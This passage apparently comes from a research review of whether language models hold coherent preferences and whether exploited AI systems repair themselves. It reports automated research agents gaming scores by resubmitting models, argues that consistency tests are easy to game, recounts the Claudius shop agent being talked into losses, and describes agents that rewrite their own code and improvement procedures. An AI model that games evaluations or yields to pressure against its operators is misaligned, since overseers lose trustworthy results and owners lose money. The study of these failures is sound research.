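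Chawla and colleagues first tested whether random noise around a single ranking could explain the inconsistencies. Suppose a model chooses A over B 60% of the time and B over C 70% of the time. If each item has one fixed score and the noise is independent, the model must choose A over C at least 70% of the time. They measured how far the models fell short of this requirement and compared the result with simulations of a single noisy ranking.

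The real shortfalls were larger than noise would produce in nearly every case, even when the wording and order stayed the same. GPT-OSS 20B, for example, would sacrifice a male athlete before a male executive, the executive before an old woman, and the old woman before the athlete. The size of the effect varied widely. The average shortfall exceeded the noise level by about 9 percentage points for OLMo 3 7B on the car dilemmas, but by only 0.02 points for Qwen 3.6 35B on city populations. A test with enough comparisons can detect inconsistencies that are too small to matter.

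Chawla and colleagues propose that a language model may combine several rankings, each consistent, and draw on different ones for different answers. This could produce cycles, just as majority voting on a company board can. A statistical model with up to five rankings predicted unseen choices at least as well as one with a single ranking in most cases. Some language models needed only one ranking. Gemma 4 31B seemed to have a single ranking for the car dilemmas but about three for jokes. The researchers acknowledge that errors that aren't independent of each other could produce similar patterns.

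If a model does combine several rankings, repair is harder to define because each ranking already satisfies Transitivity. The model could give up all but one of them. It could also keep them all but pick one at the start of a series of trades and stick to it, which would prevent losses caused by switching.

Some of the inconsistencies were about facts. DeepSeek-R1 14B seemed to use some rankings that put Denver third in population among the 50 cities and another that put it 41st. Denver is the 19th largest city in the US. Changing the model's preferences wouldn't correct these errors, because they are in its beliefs.

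### Consistent rankings with inconsistent amounts

A model can rank options perfectly and still contradict itself about how much better one is than another. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) gave six models a description of someone's preferences and asked for dollar amounts. Suppose two flights each cost $300, and a model judges that a traveller would pay up to $400 for the first and $450 for the second. Those judgments imply that the second flight's price could rise by $50 before the traveller stopped preferring it. The researchers also asked the models directly for the size of this price increase.

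The two methods gave results that differed by more than random variation could explain in 42% to 88% of comparisons, depending on the model. In 2% to 13% of comparisons, the results clearly favoured different options. This resembles preference reversal in people.

Ford and colleagues also looked for a single set of dollar values that would fit all of a model's answers for each of nine combinations of person and market. Five models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, failed on all nine, and Qwen 3.6 27B failed on four. The typical error was 2% to 6% of the price for flights and apartments but 19% to 45% for hotels.

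Errors of this kind can expose an agent to a sure loss even if its ranking is transitive. Suppose an agent ranks C above B and B above A. It values B at $20 more than A and C at $20 more than B, but values C at only $30 more than A when it compares them directly. A trader could sell it B for A and $20, sell it C for B and $20, and then buy back C for A and $30. The agent would have A again and be $10 poorer.

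Ford and colleagues tested for this mismatch between a direct comparison and a series of steps, and found it in 6% of comparisons for Qwen and up to 69% for Claude Opus 4.8. But the models were judging what someone else would pay, so their answers may not reflect preferences of their own. If a model used these answers to trade for that person, the person would bear the loss.

The studies disagree largely because they test different things:

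| Study | What the models compared | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Questions from a fixed list | Do actual choices form cycles? | Fewer cycles in more capable models |
| Buchanan and Foster | Portfolios with two features | Are rankings transitive after averaging over order? | Yes, in 85.7% to 100% of cases |
| Ajayi and colleagues | Varied statements against fixed ones | Does an improvement ever lower the win rate? | Often, with no clear effect of size |
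| Chawla and colleagues | Jokes, dilemmas and facts | Can noise around one ranking explain the cycles? | No, in nearly every case |
| Ford and colleagues | Flights, apartments and hotels | Do dollar amounts fit one utility function? | No, for every model |

Whether a model reasons before answering explains less of the disagreement. Buchanan and Foster found some of the highest consistency in models that answered immediately, while in *Incoherent Values?* models with reasoning still failed many of the runs.

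### Choosing an option and working for it

Even when a model's answers are consistent, the preferences they express may have little influence on what it does elsewhere. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), Zhou and Ackerman tried to motivate models to perform better on tasks by using their preferences. According to Wang and colleagues, Zhou and Ackerman found no reliable effect.

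A utility function fitted to a model's choices can predict more choices of the same kind without predicting how hard the model will work. For example, a model that always chooses a kayak over a mug may work no harder when someone promises it the kayak. It may not expect to receive anything, or it may already be doing its best. Its preference might also be only a consistent way of answering such questions. We can't tell which explanation is right from the lack of effect on performance.

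This gap matters for Omohundro's inference, which requires the agent to act on the loss it discovers. If a model's stated preferences don't affect its other behaviour, learning that they form a cycle may give it no reason to change anything.

Wang and colleagues reduced the gap by making models carry out the tasks they chose. When offered a shorter and a longer version of a task, models chose the shorter one more often for tedious work, such as sorting words alphabetically, than for creative work. These choices are better evidence than choices between imaginary outcomes, but they don't show that a model would give something up to avoid the longer task.

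### Where rising consistency comes from

The trend towards fewer cycles comes from comparing different models, such as Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-5.4, rather than from tracking one model as it changed. The researchers didn't show any model its choice record, let it lose money through its inconsistencies, or give it a way to change its preferences. The trend therefore isn't evidence that any model has repaired its own preferences.

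Developers' training is a much more likely cause. GLM-4.5-Hybrid without reasoning passed 79.5% of the runs in *Incoherent Values?*, while GLM-4.5 Base, which had only the initial training on text, passed 10.1%. Part of that difference may come from how Ajayi and colleagues scored the base model. They used its probabilities instead of counting its answers, and probabilities can show tiny dips that a count of 20 answers would miss.

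Buchanan and Foster showed more directly that training can give a model a particular preference. They gave Llama 3.1 8B further training towards two chosen levels of risk aversion, and its choices closely matched the target in each case. The training didn't require the model to find a fault in its old preferences or approve of the new ones.

Training might also make models more consistent without anyone intending it. A model that has learned to consider both options carefully will be less influenced by their order. Wang and colleagues found that, for professional tasks, the average position bias was equivalent to odds of about 1.8 to 1 in models that could reason before answering, compared with about 11 to 1 in models that couldn't. They had no base models for comparison, so they couldn't test which stage of training produced the preferences they measured.

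These findings are consistent with Bales's suggestion that pressure on developers to build competent systems will make those systems harder to exploit. They don't confirm it, because none of the studies measured how much users lost through a model's inconsistency or whether developers responded to such losses. To find evidence of repair, researchers would need to follow a single system that discovers its own inconsistency and is able to change the preferences behind it.

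## Whether AI systems that are exploited correct themselves

No published experiment seems to have used a money pump to take something from a language model, let the model see the loss, and given it a chance to change the preferences that caused the loss. Researchers have studied parts of this sequence separately. They have calculated what a trader could win from a model, shown models their own preference cycles, and let a model run a shop whose customers talked it into losses. They have also built systems that rewrite their own code or retrain other models.

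### Sure-loss bets against a model's forecasts

*Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) calculated how much a trader could be certain of winning by betting against 15 models at the probabilities they stated. Andrews and Sarkar gave each model a stock's last 60 daily returns and asked for the chance that the next day's return would fall within a given range. They asked about 14 overlapping events, each in a separate session, and computed the set of bets with the largest guaranteed profit.

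In one case, the model gave a small fall a 40% chance, a small rise 38.33%, and one or the other 81.67%, although the first two add up to only 78.33%. A trader could buy separate bets on the fall and the rise and sell a bet on either one happening. With a third of a dollar at stake on each of the three bets, the trader pays 26.1 cents and receives 27.2 cents. The payouts cancel whatever the stock does, so the trader keeps 1.1 cents per dollar staked.

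The guaranteed profit averaged 0.2 cents per dollar against GPT-OSS-120B, the most consistent model, and 20 cents against Mistral Small 3.2. Randomness explains little of the profit against GPT-OSS-120B, which answered 95% of the questions the same way all five times. Irrelevant remarks mattered much more, increasing the profit by up to about tenfold. A note from the user about feeling optimistic was among the remarks that increased it most.

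When the researchers asked GPT-OSS-120B about all 14 events at once, the guaranteed profit almost disappeared. In separate sessions, the model couldn't check its answers against each other, much like company branches that trade without a shared record. Asking about all the events together protects the user, as a blocking rule does, but it doesn't change the model, which could give inconsistent answers again in separate sessions.

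Nobody placed these bets, so the models had no loss to notice. The inconsistencies were also in stated probabilities, like those of the bettor with two horses, so correcting them would mean changing beliefs. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) reports that Chadwick and colleagues constructed both money pumps and sure-loss bets against language models in 2025. This is evidence that the models are vulnerable, but not that they would correct themselves.

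Andrews proposes that developers make the correction. They would give a model invented choices, calculate how badly its answers violate the axioms, and penalise the violations during training. The penalty falls to zero once any objective fits the answers, so it doesn't favour one repair of a cycle over another. Andrews accepts that a model could pass every such test and still have terrible beliefs and goals.

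Training can also improve consistency as a side effect. Andrews cites Chandak and colleagues, who trained a model to forecast real events and found that its forecasts became less open to sure-loss bets, although they hadn't trained it to be consistent. This fits Bales's account of development pressure well, at least for beliefs.

*LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational* argues that any system that works by predicting the next word must have intransitive preferences when asked to choose between actions. If so, a language model could never repair itself completely, even with training, but it could still remove its most harmful inconsistencies.

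### Asking a model about its own cycles

In *Evaluating Stability of Unreflective Alignment* (2024), Lucassen, Henry and colleagues came closest to testing whether a model would choose to repair its preferences. They drew six random cards from Dominion, a deck-building card game, asked GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 which card in each pair they would rather have, and searched the answers for cycles. They then pointed out a cycle and asked whether the model wanted to change its preferences to remove it.

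The researchers repeated this with 50 sets of cards and six versions of the final question. In half the versions the question was whether to keep the cycle, and in the other half whether to remove it, so answering yes every time would have been contradictory. GPT-4's answer was always to remove the cycle, while GPT-3.5-turbo's was sometimes to keep it. GPT-4 also had far fewer cycles to begin with.

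This weakly supports the premise that an agent would approve of repair. GPT-4 lost nothing by giving this answer and couldn't carry out the change. Lucassen and colleagues didn't ask GPT-4 which preference it would reverse or test whether its later choices were consistent. Both models are also several generations old.

The choice of a card game also makes repair look easier. Players want cards because cards help them win, so a cycle in their preferences among cards is probably a mistake about which card helps most, and they can use the aim of winning to correct it. An agent with a cycle in its preferences among things it wants for their own sake has no further aim it can use this way.

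Lucassen and colleagues think GPT-4's willingness to change could be dangerous. If a model behaves well only because of a preference it would abandon on reflection, it may stop behaving well once it gets better at reconsidering its plans.

### A shopkeeper that kept giving discounts

A shop run by an AI model provides better evidence about what happens after a real loss. In 2025, Anthropic had its AI model Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in the company's San Francisco office. The model, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers, who were Anthropic employees, over Slack.

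Customers talked Claudius into giving them discount codes and then into lowering other prices to match. It gave some items away, including a bag of chips and a tungsten cube. It lost the most money by buying many metal cubes and selling them for less than it paid. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that cost $15 online, Claudius only promised to keep the request in mind.

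One employee asked why Claudius offered a 25% discount to Anthropic staff when they made up 99% of its customers. Claudius called this "an excellent point." After more discussion, it announced that it would simplify its prices and eliminate discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

The customers exploited Claudius by persuasion and didn't need to find a cycle in its preferences. An agent with consistent preferences could have lost money in the same way if it cared enough about pleasing people. Anthropic suspects that training Claude to be a helpful assistant made it far too willing to agree to requests. If Claudius valued a happy customer more than the money, a discount may not have been a loss by its own standards.

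The episode is still evidence about noticing a problem and acting on it. After a customer described the pattern, Claudius recognised it and decided on a sensible change, but the change didn't last. Memory may have been part of the reason, because the shop's full history was too long for the model to process at once and it relied on notes. Claudius may also have remembered the plan and given in anyway when the next customer asked. That would be the difficulty Gustafsson raises for resolute choice, since adopting a plan doesn't by itself make the agent refuse a later offer.

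The shop did better after people changed how it worked. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (December 2025) describes a second phase with newer models, first Claude Sonnet 4.0 and then 4.5. Claudius could now see what it had paid for each item and collect payment before ordering. Its instructions were to research prices and delivery times before making an offer. Weeks with a loss became rare.

Anthropic also gave Claudius a manager, a second AI agent called Seymour Cash, partly to stop the giveaways. The results were mixed:

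| Concession to customers | Change after the manager arrived |
|---|---|
| Discounts | Down about 80% |
| Items given away | Down by half |
| Refunds | Tripled |
| Store credits | Doubled |

The manager blocked the most obvious kind of loss, but the shop still lost some of that money in other ways. The manager refused more than a hundred requests for lenient treatment and approved about eight times as many. Anthropic notes that it ran on the same model as Claudius and shared many of its weaknesses, and thinks the shop may have become profitable despite the manager. Requiring Claudius to follow procedures worked much better.

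People wrote those procedures, which blocked certain actions but didn't make Claudius less eager to please. Employees still tried to buy gold bars from it below the market price. During a vote on the manager's name, one employee made unsupported claims about the votes, and Claudius announced that another employee had been elected chief executive. We can't tell how much each change helped, because Anthropic made several over the same period and its employees were also getting tired of pressing for deals. Still, the lasting improvements that Anthropic describes came from people, and the one reform that Claudius announced for itself failed within days.

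### What self-rewriting agents select for

Claudius could write itself notes but couldn't alter its own program, which some other systems can do. The best-known design for such a system is the Gödel machine, which Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2003. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes it as rewriting its own code once it has proved that the change will increase its expected utility. It needs a utility function from the start, so it can't begin with preferences that cycle through A, B and C.

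Proofs of this kind are impossible to find for most real changes. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, therefore replaced them with tests. Their system starts with one coding agent and repeats these steps:

1. It picks an agent from an archive, favouring those with high scores and few descendants.
2. The agent studies the records of its own performance on programming problems, proposes a new feature, and adds it to its own code.
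3. The system tests the new version and adds it to the archive if it runs and can still edit code.

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the problems on one benchmark, up from 20%, and 30.7% on another, up from 14.2%. The improvements included better editing tools and ways to handle long inputs.

This is good evidence that an AI system can find a weakness in its own records and correct it in its own code, which is much of what the reactive route requires. But the language model that made the agent's decisions stayed frozen. If that model had a preference cycle, the agent couldn't have changed it. At most, the agent could have added a rule to the surrounding code to block the cycle, such as one that corrected for the order of the options.

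The researchers also chose the tests and fixed the procedure for selecting agents, so the system never had to decide what counted as an improvement. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) describes a related system called SICA, a coding agent that edits its whole codebase and lets the version with the best test results direct the next change. According to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), the Huxley-Gödel Machine instead guides its search with a measure of an agent's whole line of descendants. *Hyperagents* (2026) extends the Darwin Gödel Machine so that agents can also edit the procedure they use to improve themselves.

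These systems select for better performance on tasks, or for getting better at improving, so they would select for consistency only where inconsistency lowered the score. Suppose an agent had three ways to fix a bug and kept switching between them until it ran out of time. A version that ranked the three consistently would do better, but so would a version with a rule that stopped it after two comparisons. The test would reward both equally, even though only the first had repaired its preferences.

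### AI researchers that retrain other models

Changing a language model's preferences usually means retraining the model, and AI systems can now do some of this work. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 try to correct ten faults in small open-weight models. The faults included deception, revealing private information, and sycophancy, which here meant giving up a correct answer because the user believed something else.

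Five agents worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, proposed training methods, and tried each one for about 30 minutes on a single chip. For all ten faults, the top-scoring method also improved results on a test the agents had never seen. On the seven faults with ideas from human researchers, the agents' best method beat the best human idea. However, the human researchers submitted one idea and couldn't revise it after seeing the results, as the agents could.

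Chen and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 5 write training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours, the retrained model scored 65% on an automated audit of the ten faults, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. The winning method used only about 2,400 training examples.

The sycophancy result suggests that an outside system could correct something like Claudius's weakness, although resisting a false belief is different from refusing a discount. But people chose all ten faults, and none was a case of inconsistent preferences. The agents were also changing other models, so they never had to decide whether to give up one of their own preferences. Neither these agents nor the self-rewriting ones chose to make their own preferences consistent.

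The technical gap may not be large. A developer could turn Andrews's penalty into an eleventh test and ask the agents to improve the score, and could even have them retrain a copy of the model they run on. This would show whether an AI system can carry out a repair, but the developer would still be the one who decided to make it.

The agents might also pass the test in a way nobody intended. Chen and colleagues caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, most often when an agent resubmitted the same model to try for a higher score by chance. A consistency test would be easy to cheat on. Andrews and Sarkar note that a forecaster who is certain of one outcome is perfectly coherent, however absurd the forecast. Similarly, a model that always chose whichever option came first in the alphabet would have no preference cycles.
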